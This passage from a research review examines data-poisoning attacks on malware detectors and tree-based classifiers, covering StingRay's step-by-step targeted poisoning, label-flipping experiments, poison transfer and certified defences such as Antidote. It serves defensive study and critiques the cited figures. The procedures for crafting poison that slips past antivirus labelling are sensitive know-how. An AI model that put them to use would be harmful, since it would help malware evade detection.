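Chen and colleagues assumed the false labels rather than obtaining them from a labelling service. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes the work as a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker falsifies labels directly. A real attacker would have to get past antivirus engines, and disguise alone may not be enough. In *DroidBreaker* (2026), Scano, Soi and colleagues altered malicious apps to avoid detection, but on average 13% of about 70 engines still flagged them. Under the rule for that paper's own datasets, a single detection keeps an app out of the harmless class.

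Chen and colleagues tried to keep the crafted apps working by limiting the changes, but did not report testing whether the apps still ran. Adding permissions or hardware features to a manifest is safe because, as Scano and colleagues note, it introduces no code that could disrupt an app. Removing them is riskier because, as Abaid and colleagues point out, an app must declare the permissions and hardware it uses. Changing code is riskier still. After Scano and colleagues repaired one earlier evasion attack, all 100 of its altered apps installed, but none of the 50 they ran worked until they made a further repair. That attack transplanted whole sections of code, a much larger change than adding a few API calls.

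A broken app is useless for evasion but could still poison the training set, because the detector extracts its features without running it. However, if the app can no longer do harm, the label "harmless" is arguably correct, and the experiment does not show working malware entering the training set under a false label.

The most plausible route into real training data is the app store, because an operator who treats every store app as harmless would give a crafted app the label the attacker wants. But the attacker would need a great many apps. Chen and colleagues drew 8,000 harmless training apps from a pool of 242,500. If an operator sampled such a pool at random, the attacker would have to add about 81,000 crafted apps to it for about 2,000 to end up among the 8,000. Careful operators also check store apps. Abaid and colleagues downloaded 7,000 from Google Play and kept only 3,862 after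 discarding those that two or more scanners flagged. Yang and colleagues note that operators may also check where files came from or review them by hand.

Real markets also have far more harmless apps than malware, unlike the evenly divided data in the attack experiments. When Chen and colleagues tested KuafuDet with up to 50 harmless apps for each malicious one, accuracy fell from 96.40% to 93.75%. A detector that called every app harmless would score 98% at that ratio. With 4,000 malicious and 200,000 harmless apps, 93.75% accuracy means 12,750 errors. Even if all 4,000 malicious apps were missed, at least 8,750 harmless apps were labeled malicious. If the system fed those labels back into training, as its design requires, it would add thousands of false labels even without an attacker.

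## Targeted attacks without control of labels, 2018–2019

Chen and colleagues assumed that their crafted apps would enter the training set with false labels. StingRay, a targeted attack that Suciu and colleagues designed in 2018, needs no false labels. It is aimed at one chosen input, the target, whose features the attacker can read but cannot change. An outside source, such as a pool of antivirus engines, labels every training example.

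### How StingRay builds its poison

The simplest targeted attack would add the target itself to the training set under the wrong label, but this attacker cannot set labels. StingRay instead uses examples that already have the label the attacker wants and makes them look slightly more like the target. The full procedure appears in *Technical Report* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the conference paper:

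1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the labelled data they have.
2. They pick a random example that has the desired label and lies within a set distance of the target in feature space.
3. They change a small random selection of its features to match the target's.
4. They estimate how much this one example would affect a classifier, and discard it if the effect exceeds a limit.
5. They add the example to the poison, retrain the surrogate and return to step 2. They stop when the surrogate misclassifies the target and the poison has reached a minimum size, or when the poison reaches a maximum size.
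6. They measure the surrogate's overall performance. If it has fallen too far, or the surrogate still classifies the target correctly, they call off the attack.

In the Android version, the target is a malicious app and the attacker starts from harmless ones. The attacker might add the target's request to read the state of the Wi-Fi connection to one harmless app, and a different permission to another. No single app looks much like the target, but together they lead the classifier to associate the target's features with harmless apps. Copying more features into each app would reduce the number of apps needed, but would make each one more likely to stand out or be labeled malicious.

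The procedure does not depend on the type of model. It can be used against trees, which have no usable gradient, because the attacker only has to retrain the surrogate and look at its predictions. Suciu and colleagues used a gradient to craft images for a neural network, but not for the other models they attacked.

They measure collateral damage with the performance drop ratio (PDR), which is the poisoned classifier's performance divided by the clean one's. Despite the name, a higher ratio means less damage. Performance is accuracy for balanced data and the F1 score for data with few positives. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positives that the classifier finds).

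### Four applications and one forest

Suciu and colleagues attacked four systems, rebuilding those that were not public. Only one was a malware detector, and a different one used a random forest. The results below are for a white-box attacker, and the poison counts are averages.

| Application | Model | Attacks | Poison limit | Poison used | Success rate | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Convolutional neural network | 100 | 64 | 16 | 70% | 0.97 |
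| Android malware detection | Linear support vector machine | 1,717 | 425 | 77 | 50% | 0.99 |
| Prediction of software exploits | Linear support vector machine | 1,932 | 20 | 7 | 6% | 1.00 |
| Prediction of data breaches | Random forest | 2,002 | 50 | 18 | 34% | 0.98 |

The Android detector was a copy of Drebin, which is a linear model, so the attack's 50% success rate was measured on a linear model. The limit of 425 apps was 0.5% of the detector's training set. All the Android attacks tried to get malware past the detector. Suciu and colleagues introduced the problem with the example of a developer who wants the detector to block a competitor's harmless app, but they did not test that case.

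The exploit predictor uses Twitter posts and public databases to estimate whether criminals will exploit a known software flaw. An attacker can post misleading tweets about other flaws but cannot edit the databases, which probably explains the attack's low success rate.

### The attack on the forest

The random forest predicted whether an organisation would suffer a data breach. Its 74 features included signs of badly configured servers and the history of the organisation's addresses on public blacklists of machines involved in spam or other abuse. The data covered 2,292 organisations, 382 of them with a reported breach, and half went into the training set.

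The simulated attacker plans to hack one organisation without the forest predicting a breach. They choose other organisations with no reported breach and make those organisations' blacklist histories resemble the target's. The labels stay correct in the sense that nobody has reported a breach at these organisations.

For example, if the target reaches a leaf that holds four breached organisations and three others, the tree predicts a breach. If the attacker changes the histories of two more unbreached organisations so that they reach the same leaf, the majority becomes five to four for "no breach". The attacker has to do something similar in most of the trees. The 18 organisations in an average attack were about 1.6% of the training set, but they equalled nearly a tenth of the roughly 191 breached organisations in it.

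The overall success rate of 34% is the average of two scenarios. The attack succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker could influence only a limited number of the blacklist features, and 63% of the time when the attacker had wider control. Suciu and colleagues describe two attackers. One has compromised a single blacklist and can alter the records of many organisations. The other has broken into a few organisations and uses their machines to damage those organisations' reputations on every blacklist. Suciu and colleagues don't state which attacker achieved which rate, but the one with a single blacklist presumably had the more limited control.

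If so, the more successful attack is also harder to carry out with correct labels. Breaking into an organisation is itself a breach, and if anyone reports it, the organisation's label changes to the one the attacker does not want. Suciu and colleagues acknowledge that this attacker would need extra skill to stay unnoticed.

The forest was also a weak classifier, with an F1 score of 60% on clean data, which a PDR of 0.98 would lower to about 59%. A model this inaccurate probably classifies many targets correctly by a narrow margin, so the 63% rate may not carry over to a forest as accurate as a good malware detector.

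### What happens when the attacker knows less

Suciu and colleagues restricted the attacker along the FAIL dimensions for the image classifier and the Android detector, to measure how much each kind of knowledge helps the attacker. They tested the attack on the forest only at the two levels of leverage already described, so these experiments don't show how well it would work on a forest whose features or training data were secret.

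The table shows the results for the linear Android detector. "Expected" is the success rate on the attacker's surrogate, and "actual" is the success rate on the victim when the attacker launches only the attacks that worked on the surrogate.

| Attacker | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge and leverage | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
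| Uses a different training algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Does not know the algorithm's settings | 38% | 35% |
| Has a tenth of the training set | 69% | 27% |
| Has 43,865 similar apps but none of the training set | 36% | 29% |
| Has 8,514 similar apps but none of the training set | 53% | 21% |
| Can change only manifest features | 32% | 32% |
| Can change only manifest features and has a tenth of the training set | 49% | 16% |

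Hiding features did by far the most to stop the attack. It also misled the attacker, who expected to succeed about 80% of the time but almost always failed. Hiding the algorithm did much less. These results support security companies' common practice of keeping features secret, at least for a linear detector. But Drebin has 545,333 features, so even the attacker who knew 60% of them was missing about 218,000. A company that hides only a handful of features should not expect the same protection.

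Suciu and colleagues concluded that feature secrecy and limited leverage had the largest effects. Their figures support this better for secrecy than for leverage. With the full training set, an attacker who could change only the manifest succeeded 32% of the time, more often than an attacker with full leverage and a tenth of the data. The manifest-only attacker's lowest success rate, 12%, came with only 851 training apps.

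By contrast, the restrictions made little difference to the attack on the neural network. It succeeded 70% of the time with full knowledge and between 62% and 78% under every restriction, including one that hid 66% of the pixels. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so hiding some of them may conceal little. How much secrecy helps therefore depends on the model and the data, and a forest could behave like either of these systems or like neither. Yang and colleagues have since poisoned several malware detectors by manipulating labels, without knowing the detectors' features, so secrecy does not protect against every targeted attack.

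### Would the poison keep its labels?

Suciu and colleagues checked this for Android by building real apps. They added ten features from a target to the manifest of each harmless app, repackaged the apps and submitted them to VirusTotal. They planned 25,482 apps, but 5,850 did not produce valid files. VirusTotal returned malicious labels for another 7,785, probably because antivirus products had begun to detect the original apps after the Drebin researchers labelled them. Of the remaining 11,847, 89% were still labelled harmless.

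An attacker could avoid most of the 7,785 failures by starting from apps that scan as clean today, so 89% is a reasonable estimate of how often an altered app would keep its label. But that estimate covers only changes to the manifest. The 50% success rate came from attacks that could also alter features of the code, and Suciu and colleagues did not test whether apps altered that way would keep their labels.

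### Three defences

Suciu and colleagues tested StingRay against three ways of cleaning a training set. One of these, Micromodels, was designed for detecting network intrusions. It trains a separate classifier on data from each of several periods, and the classifiers vote on which training examples look suspicious. It assumes that an attack is brief and so affects only a few of the classifiers.

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) measures how much each training example harms overall performance and removes the most harmful ones. This is a suitable defense against availability attacks, but StingRay's examples do little overall harm, and step 4 of its procedure removes any with a large effect. RONI is also slow, because the number of classifiers it trains grows with the training set.

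The third defence was their own variant, target-aware RONI. It starts from a target that the defender already knows the model has misclassified. The defender trains many classifiers on small random subsets of the data, keeps the subsets whose classifiers get the target right, and adds one suspect example to each. If enough of the retrained classifiers get the target wrong, the defender discards that example. This can help repair a model after an incident, but it cannot detect an attack that nobody has noticed.

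RONI repeatedly timed out against the attacks on the forest. Target-aware RONI corrected 20% of the wrong predictions, with a PDR of 0.96. Micromodels corrected 55% but lowered the PDR to 0.91, a larger loss of general performance than the poison had caused. Micromodels suited this application because blacklist histories have reliable dates.

The defences did worse elsewhere. On the Android detector, RONI detected none of the poison, target-aware RONI corrected 15% of the errors, and Micromodels rejected the entire training set. On the exploit predictor, target-aware RONI corrected 40% of the errors but reduced the PDR to 0.67. None of the three was practical for the image classifier. Suciu and colleagues concluded that an attacker can easily bypass existing defences by crafting examples that each have less impact. This is plausible for both forms of RONI, but it does not explain how an attacker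 would defeat Micromodels, which corrected more than half of the forest's errors.

### Does poison made for one model harm another?

An attacker without access to the victim's model can design poison on a surrogate model, but depends on the poison transferring, or also working on the victim's model. According to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), using a surrogate became the most studied approach for poisoners with limited knowledge. Suciu and colleagues had earlier tested transfer mainly between similar models. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019), Demontis, Melis and colleagues tested it between different types of model, including random forests.

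They studied availability attacks. Their black-box attacker knows the features but not the victim's training data or type of model, and cannot query the model. The attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate and moves each poison point along the surrogate's gradient to raise the surrogate's error on clean data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* classifies attacks of this kind as ones in which the attacker can alter both labels and features, so this attacker can change labels, while StingRay's cannot.

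Demontis and colleagues derived an approximate rule for how well such poison transfers. Let g be the gradient of the victim's error with respect to a poison point, and let θ be the angle between g and the surrogate's gradient. If the attacker moves the point a small distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, then

increase in the victim's error ≈ ε · |g| · cos θ.

Poison therefore transfers best when the victim is sensitive to small changes (|g| is large) and the two gradients point the same way (cos θ is near 1). In tests on handwritten digits, alignment was only a rough guide for poisoning. Its correlation with the damage done by transferred poison, relative to the damage done by a white-box attack, was 0.31, compared with 0.91 for evasion. The rule can't be applied to a forest, which has no usable gradient, so only an experiment can show whether poison transfers to one.

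Demontis and colleagues ran that experiment on two small image tasks, telling handwritten eights from nines (500 training images) and recognising one person's face (300). They generated the poison using eight surrogates, two versions each of four models that have usable gradients. The victims included two forests of 100 trees, one with unlimited depth and one with limited depth (six levels for the digits). The table gives test error without poison and the range of errors across the eight surrogates when poison made up 20% of the training data.

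| Victim | Digits, clean | Digits, poisoned | Faces, clean | Faces, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, unlimited depth | 5% | 5% | 21% | 24–30% |
| Random forest, limited depth | 5% | 5–6% | 22% | 24–31% |
| Linear support vector machine, complex version | 4% | 10–41% | 14% | 23–47% |
| Convolutional neural network | 4% | 3–11% | 26% | 33–37% |

The attack barely affected the forests on the digits, even with one poison image for every four clean ones. On the faces, it raised their error by two to nine percentage points, much less than the largest increases for the support vector machine. With 5% poison, both forests' error on the faces stayed at 22–23%.

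Demontis and colleagues suggested that forests have enough capacity to fit odd training points without changing their predictions on other inputs. Breiman's results on scattered label errors are consistent with this. But the poison was designed to shift the boundaries of smoother models, and none of the surrogates was a tree. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite ranking of models when lists of paid workers contained false entries. The robustness that Demontis and colleagues observed may therefore be due more to a mismatch between poison and victim than to a general property of forests.

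They wrote that gradient-based attacks could not poison a random forest and that they knew of no existing attack on one. Wang, Chen, Suciu and their colleagues had all published attacks on random forests by then, so the remark is true only of attacks that optimise poison against the forest itself. Calzavara and colleagues published an attack built for decision trees five years later.

The same forests resisted poisoning but were vulnerable to evasion. When Demontis and colleagues left the training data unchanged and slightly altered the test digits, with changes designed using other models, the error of 30-tree forests rose from 2% to between 42% and 54%. They traced the increase to thresholds very close to the extreme values of a pixel. One node separated eights from nines by testing whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to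 0.028.

For Android malware, they tested forests only against evasion. The forests missed 5% of malware without an attack and at most 15% when the attacker added up to 30 features to each app, while the complex linear support vector machine missed up to 99%. The changes affected few features, so they were unlikely to mislead many trees at once. This result does not show whether transferred poison would harm a forest trained to detect malware. Neither team tested targeted poison designed on a different type of model against any forest.

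## Label flipping against trees and forests, 2020–2026

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker can change the labels of training examples but not their features or anything else. StingRay's attacker, by contrast, could not set labels. Label flipping needs no gradient or surrogate model, and it works against any classifier that learns from labels.

Most studies of label flipping against tree models choose the examples at random. A few use a rule, such as flipping the labels of the malicious files that look most typical of malware. These rules use the data but don't take into account the victim's learning algorithm. The attack by Calzavara and colleagues does, by calculating how a known tree will respond to each flip.

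### What random flips do to a tree

A tree that grows without a depth limit keeps splitting until the labels in each leaf agree. If a harmless file is labeled "malicious", the tree will usually build a small leaf around it, and any new file that lands there gets the wrong label. In the extreme case, each prediction depends on a single training label, so an attacker who flips a share f of the labels at random makes about the same share of predictions wrong.

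Averaging removes most of the damage from label flipping at low flip rates, but much less of it at high ones. Suppose a prediction depends on the majority of five labels, each flipped independently. With 10% of labels flipped, the chance that three or more of the five are wrong is 0.9%. That chance rises to 5.8% with 20% flipped and 10.4% with 25% flipped.

In Breiman's design, nearly two thirds of the trees train on any given false label, so the forest does not average over independent labels. Other training examples correct for a false label only to the extent that random features lead different trees to group the new file with different neighbours. A forest should therefore do better than a single tree, by an amount that depends on the data and on how varied the trees are.

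### Flips chosen by a rule

A rule-based attack scores each training example and flips the labels of those that score highest. Two such attacks from 2021, both designed against spam filters, compute their scores using entropy and K-Medoids clustering, respectively.

Entropy can measure how uncertain an example's class is. If five of an example's ten nearest neighbours are malicious and five harmless, the entropy of those labels is 1. If nine of the ten agree, it is 0.47. K-Medoids sorts the examples into K groups, each built around one of its own members, called the medoid. It picks the medoids that minimize the total distance from the examples to their medoids. The farther an example is from its medoid, the less typical it is of its group.

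Either score lets an attacker choose whether to flip uncertain examples or typical ones. Flipping uncertain examples moves the boundary between the classes where the evidence is weak. Flipping typical ones puts false labels where many future inputs will fall, but the true labels around them may outnumber them. The two spam attacks aimed to get spam past a naive Bayes filter, a simple probabilistic classifier, without disturbing normal mail. Flipping 20% of the labels raised the share of spam the filter missed by about 20% on two collections of email. The same flips also lowered the accuracy of decision trees and random forests.

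Chang and Im's 2020 method starts from the distributions of the features, which affect how much damage a flipped label does to a tree. In an invented example, a training set has 50 malicious and 50 harmless files, and one feature occurs in 40 of the malicious files and 5 of the harmless ones. Splitting on this feature gives an information gain of 0.40. Flipping ten labels at random, spread evenly over all the files, lowers the gain to about 0.24. If the attacker instead flips the labels of ten malicious files that have the feature, the gain falls to 0.18, and the tree is more likely to split on a less useful feature.

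Ramirez, Yoon and colleagues (2021) used a rule much like this one in *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration*. Their detectors used counts of short system-call sequences to identify Android apps that leak data. They grew decision trees to find the most influential sequences, then relabelled malicious examples as harmless only if those sequences occurred in them. The attacker must have the dataset and know its features, but needs no access to the victim's model. They found that missed malware rose far more than false alarms, as one would expect when every flip changes a malicious label to a harmless one.

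### Eight malware detectors

*Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, by Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, tested random label flips on 216,352 Windows files, of which 140,849 were malicious. Each file had 54 features, extracted without running the program. The researchers trained eight models on 85% of the files and tested them on the rest. They then retrained the models with 10% of the labels in each class flipped, and again with 20%. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

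| Model | Clean | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 59.65 | 51.92 | 40.26 |
| Random forest | 83.65 | 80.13 | 72.80 |
| Nearest neighbour | 97.42 | 86.59 | 82.15 |
| Logistic regression | 92.33 | 83.26 | 77.58 |
| Support vector machine | 92.03 | 66.99 | 75.39 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 72.98 | 72.39 | 62.69 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 71.93 | 83.33 | 76.85 |
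| Perceptron | 75.39 | 40.16 | 49.37 |

At 20% poisoning, the tree lost 19 points and the forest 11. But the tree was a poor detector even before poisoning. Since 65% of the files were malicious, calling every file malicious would have beaten it. The tree scored 99.96% on its training data and 59.65% on the test data, an unusually large gap for files from a single collection. Poisoning even improved the multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network.

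The test labels may also be wrong. Aryal and colleagues write that they poisoned only the training data, but their accuracy, precision and recall figures imply that the positive class made up about 35% of the test set in the clean run, 38% at 10% poisoning and 41% at 20%. This share would have stayed the same in an unaltered test set. Flipping 10% and 20% of the labels in each class of the test set would produce almost exactly this rise.

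If that happened, even a perfect detector would have scored only 90% and then 80%. A detector with true accuracy a, tested on labels of which a random share f are false, scores

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f.

Solving for a gives the forest a true accuracy of about 88% at both flip rates, higher than its clean score. The same calculation gives the nearest-neighbour model an impossible 104% at the higher rate, so this correction cannot make the figures reliable. The size of the forest's accuracy loss in this experiment is uncertain.

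The paper defines positives as malware, but 35% is the share of harmless files in the data, so its "recall" seems to be the share of harmless files that the model recognised. If so, the clean forest caught nearly all the malware but wrongly flagged 46% of the harmless files.

Aryal and colleagues concluded from the experiment with 10% of labels flipped that trees and forests were more robust than the other detectors. The test accuracies don't support this for the tree. Its accuracy on the poisoned training data stayed high, at 96.77%, but 10% of those labels were false, so the tree must have memorised many of the false labels.

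### Seven families of malware

Random flips have a different effect when there are more than two classes. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) trained models to classify files from Malicia, a collection of Windows malware, by family. The data included no harmless files. They kept the seven families with at least 50 examples, 8,054 files in all. Winwebsec accounted for 4,360 of these, and the four smallest families had between 53 and 74 each. The tree models used features based on how often each machine instruction occurred in a file.

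Between 10% and 100% of the labels in each family were flipped, in steps of ten percentage points. The random forest and three versions of gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and an ordinary gradient boosting machine) all reached about 98% accuracy or more on clean data. The forest's accuracy then fell almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were false. XGBoost did slightly better than the forest, and LightGBM performed almost identically to XGBoost. The ordinary gradient boosting machine held up far better, about as well as a small neural network. The support vector machine's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were false.

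That last result would be impossible with two classes, because the false label becomes the majority once more than half the labels are false. With seven classes, if the errors are spread evenly over the six wrong families, the right label remains the most common in each family until about 86% of the labels are false.

Bhargava and Stamp had expected boosting to suffer most, since textbooks treat mislabelled data as its weakness, and they found it interesting that LightGBM was so much weaker than ordinary gradient boosting, from which it derives. Tree size may explain the difference. In widely used software, ordinary gradient boosting grows trees only three levels deep by default, too shallow to isolate single files, while XGBoost and LightGBM grow larger ones. The forest, whose trees usually grow to full depth, did worst of the four. If tree size is the reason, limiting depth would have helped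 the forest too, but they did not test this.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here of performance on the small families. A model could misclassify every Harebot file and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Harebot had 53 files. If 10% of every family's labels moved evenly to the other six, about 48 Harebot files would keep their correct label, and more than 130 files from other families would be wrongly labeled "Harebot".

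### Detectors that keep learning

The experiments so far train a model once. When operators retrain a detector, fresh labels may dilute the false ones. *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning for Android Malware Classifiers* (McFadden, Kan and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly this happens for a random forest, a linear support vector machine and a neural network.

The researchers trained each poisoned model on Android apps from 2014, with 2% to 16% of the labels flipped, and tested it month by month on apps from 2015 to 2018. They retrained it using active learning, in which the model selects the new apps it classifies with the least confidence and the operator adds them, with labels, to the training data. They compared each poisoned model with a clean model retrained the same way. A poisoned model counts as recovered in the first month in which its F1 score comes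 within a set margin of the clean model's. The recovery rate is the share of later months in which its score stays within that margin.

With a margin of 0.05, the three types of model took an average of nine months to recover, and their average recovery rate was 70%. The forest's rate was apparently slightly higher, at 73%. When the forest had to match the clean model fully, its rate fell to 36%, compared with 42% for the three models together. McFadden and colleagues concluded that the recovery rate depended more on the amounts of poison and new labels than on the type of model.

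Nine months is a long time for a detector to miss malware. The clean model used for comparison can also lose accuracy as apps change, which may explain some of the apparent recovery. Recovery also depends on correct new labels, so an attacker who could still flip labels after the first round of training could presumably prevent it.

### Flips in network-traffic data

The most direct comparison of single trees with forests comes from network security. In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024) flipped 5% to 25% of the labels at random in four intrusion and botnet detection datasets. The datasets ranged from 1,367 examples (BotDroid) to 692,703 (CIC-IDS-2017).

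Their headline figures are for UNSW-NB15, a set of 82,332 network traffic records. With 15% of the labels flipped, the decision tree's accuracy fell by 15.04% and its false positive rate rose by 14.85%. The forest's accuracy fell by 8.5%. The results with 10% of the labels flipped show the same ranking on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Tree, clean | Tree, 10% flipped | Forest, clean | Forest, 10% flipped |
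|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 99.90 | 83.58 | 99.87 | 93.83 |
| CTU-13 | 99.76 | 83.38 | 99.81 | 95.95 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 99.95 | 85.08 | 99.95 | 97.53 |
| BotDroid | 97.78 | 88.08 | 98.15 | 95.57 |

These results don't fit the headline figure of a 15.04% loss at 15% flips, because on UNSW-NB15 the tree had already lost 16.3 points at 10%. The losses are also larger than one would expect. At that rate, a tree whose predictions each depended on one label would lose about 10 points, but on three of the datasets the tree lost 15 or 16.

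The way the flips were made may explain this. The algorithm that Paracha and colleagues published does not restore the original labels between poisoning levels. If the flips accumulated, about 14% of the labels would have been false at the nominal 10% level and 25% to 27% at the nominal 15% level, depending on whether a later round could flip a label back. The 14% is close to the tree's losses in the table. The 25% to 27% is close to the share of poisoned examples that the tree misclassified on UNSW-NB15 at the 15% level, which they measured at 27%, compared with 11% for the forest. Correcting for accumulated flips would change the rates but not the ranking of tree and forest.

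They also examined how label flips change a tree's structure by reducing each dataset to three combined features and measuring how much the tree relied on each. On BotDroid, the most important feature accounted for 90% of the total importance in the clean tree and 61% with 10% of the labels flipped. The other two rose from 7% to 20% and from 2% to 18%. The poisoned tree was therefore making many more splits on features that had been almost useless before, as expected when a tree builds leaves around false labels.

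Paracha and colleagues called the forest the most resilient of their six models. Their figures for the support vector machine and naive Bayes are identical in every detailed table, which is very unlikely to be correct, so their results for the models other than trees need caution. They also quoted 96.54% as the accuracy of both the tree and the forest in the study by Aryal and colleagues, but that was the accuracy on the poisoned training data. On the test data, the tree scored 40.26% and the forest scored 72.80%.

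*A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, a later work by Paracha, describes SecureLearn, a defence that combines data cleaning with training on deliberately altered examples. SecureLearn kept accuracy above 90% for trees, forests and two other kinds of model under three poisoning attacks.

### Do forests resist flips better than single trees?

Forests generally withstand random label flips better than single trees, probably because of the averaging described above. The forest lost less than the tree on all four of the network-security datasets and in the eight-detector study, though that study has faults. The nearest-neighbour models of Paracha and colleagues show the same effect in a simpler form. With 25% of BotDroid's labels flipped, a model that took the majority of three neighbours scored 69%, and one that took the majority of fifteen scored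 89%.

The forest's advantage over a single tree can shrink to almost nothing. When Ramirez and colleagues flipped labels at random, at what they called a 25% poisoning rate, their forest's score fell from 99.51% to 82.50% and their tree's from 98.77% to 81.98%. Logistic regression fell only from 97.44% to 92.97%. The poisoning rate is hard to interpret because the forest still scored 64.59% at "100%", whereas a model trained entirely on reversed labels should get nearly everything wrong. Perhaps the researchers added flipped copies to the original examples, in which case "100%" would mean one false label for each true one. The results also appear to contain a copying error, since all the tree's scores at 25% are identical to the forest's at 50%.

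It is much less clear that forests resist flips better than other models. In the Malicia experiment, the forest was the least robust of the models that had worked well on clean data. A linear model has little flexibility to fit individual false labels, so random errors on both sides of its boundary tend to cancel out. In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) likewise found that random flips could seriously harm an ordinary forest, although random changes to features barely affected it.

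Flip rates are harder to compare between datasets with different class balances. Suppose 100 apps in a training set of 1,000 are malicious, roughly the proportion in real Android data. Flipping 10% of each class relabels 10 malicious apps as harmless and 90 harmless apps as malicious. Half of the 180 apps now labelled malicious are then mislabelled. In an evenly divided dataset, the same flip rate would mislabel only a tenth of the apps labelled malicious.

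An attack that keeps the proportions of the two labels fixed can still mislabel most of the malware. *RPAL* (McFadden, Kan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of recovery, kept them fixed on data with 10% malware. To flip 8% of all labels this way, an attacker must relabel 4% of the dataset in each direction, which mislabels 40% of the malware. Flipping 16% mislabels 80% of it. If the study's rates referred to all labels, it is no surprise that models using Drebin's features usually failed to recover within two years at the highest rate.

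The direction of the flips also matters. If an attacker flips 10% of the labels in an evenly divided dataset, all from malware to harmless, a fifth of the malware is mislabeled. With symmetric flips, it would be a tenth. One-sided flips also push every uncertain verdict toward the same class, which is how the false entries in the lists of paid workers did so much harm to the forest Wang and colleagues tested. Most flipping experiments since 2020 have been symmetric, so they probably understate what the same number of flips could do for an attacker who only wants malware to pass.

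The choice of measure can make the same attack look harmless or severe. Nowroozi, Jadalla and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Label Flipping Attacks in Malicious URL Detectors Using Ensemble Trees*, flipped 2% to 5% of the labels used to train forests that recognise malicious web addresses. On one dataset, they reported an attack success rate of 57% with 4% of labels flipped and 61% with 5% flipped. The forest's accuracy on its training data was 96.08% at 4% and 95.19% at 5%. A forest that ignored every false label and got everything else right would have scored 96% and 95%, so one cannot tell from these accuracies alone whether the attack worked.

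### Who could flip a tenth of the labels?

In the eight-detector study, a tenth of the training set is about 18,400 files, and a fifth is about 36,800. Aryal and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker is unlikely to have access to training data in most situations, but suggested that crowdsourced collections such as VirusTotal could provide it. Malware detectors rely heavily on labels from such platforms, as *Trust under siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) notes. However, antivirus engines assign those labels, not the people who submit the files.

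An attacker needs write access to the label database to flip labels directly on this scale, as a dishonest employee, a compromised supplier of labelled data or an intruder might have. The administrators of the paid-work sites had this kind of control over one class. A service that learns from users' reports of spam or malicious addresses is also vulnerable if an attacker can run enough accounts to dominate the reports.

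Studies often describe random label flipping as a black-box attack because it requires no knowledge of the model. In FAIL terms, the attacker knows almost nothing but can change labels at will. An attacker with that much access could probably also read the features and labels, and would then have little reason to flip labels at random.

Flipping labels at random estimates the average harm from a given number of flips, while an attacker wants the most harmful set of flips. There are about 17 trillion ways to flip 10 labels in a set of 100, so a test that tries a few of them at random will almost certainly miss the worst.

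Defences tested on random flips have the same limitation. Nowroozi and colleagues corrected suspicious labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours, which raised the forest's training accuracy from 96.08% to 99.89%. This comparison exposes an isolated false label because the labels around it are true. If the attacker flips a whole cluster of similar files, the neighbours will also have false labels, and the defence may even change the remaining true labels to false ones.

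## Proofs and split training sets as limits on an attacker, 2020–2023

Experiments cannot show that every possible attack fails, so some researchers have tried to prove that no attacker with a given budget could change a particular prediction. Such a proof, called a certificate, also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni produced the first certificates for decision trees with a tool called Antidote, described in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019) and presented at a conference in 2020.

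### What Antidote proves

The defender has a training set T and suspects that an attacker contributed up to n of its examples, but doesn't know which ones. The malicious examples can have any features and any labels. The clean training set must then be one of the sets that remain after deleting at most n examples from T:

Δₙ(T) = {T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n}.

A prediction is robust if trees trained on each of these sets would all give the input the same label. The attacker's examples, whichever they were, then made no difference to that prediction. Each proof covers one input. It applies to a training set that may already contain poison, and doesn't show that the prediction would stay the same if an attacker added n new examples to a clean set.

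The obvious method is to train a tree on every set in Δₙ(T) and compare the answers. Drews and colleagues give an example with 13 points, where an attacker may have added up to two of them. There are 78 ways to delete two points, 13 ways to delete one and one way to delete none, so the defender must train 92 trees. With 1,000 points and up to 10 malicious ones, the defender must train about 10²³ trees.

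### Training on every set at once

Antidote avoids this with abstract interpretation, a technique for checking software that runs a program on a description of many inputs instead of on each input separately. Here the description is the pair (T, n), which stands for all the sets in Δₙ(T). The technique suits decision trees because a split's score depends only on label counts, and it is easy to work out how far a count can change when up to n examples are removed.

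In the 13-point example, the best split sends seven white points and two black ones to the left, and four black points to the right. It remains a best split whichever two points the defender deletes. An input that goes left is labeled "white" because 7/9 (0.78) of the points there are white. Deleting two white points lowers that share to 5/7 (0.71), and deleting both black points raises it to 1. The share therefore always lies between 0.71 and 1, which shows that the prediction is safe without building 92 separate trees.

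For deeper trees, Antidote follows only the path that the input would take:

1. It calculates the range of scores that each candidate split could have across all the sets.
2. It keeps every split that might be the best on at least one of them.
3. For each split it keeps, it discards the examples that would go to the other side from the input, and repeats the procedure on the rest until it reaches the maximum depth.
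4. It calculates the range of possible shares for each label at the end of the path. If the lowest possible share of one label is above the highest possible share of every other, the prediction is safe.

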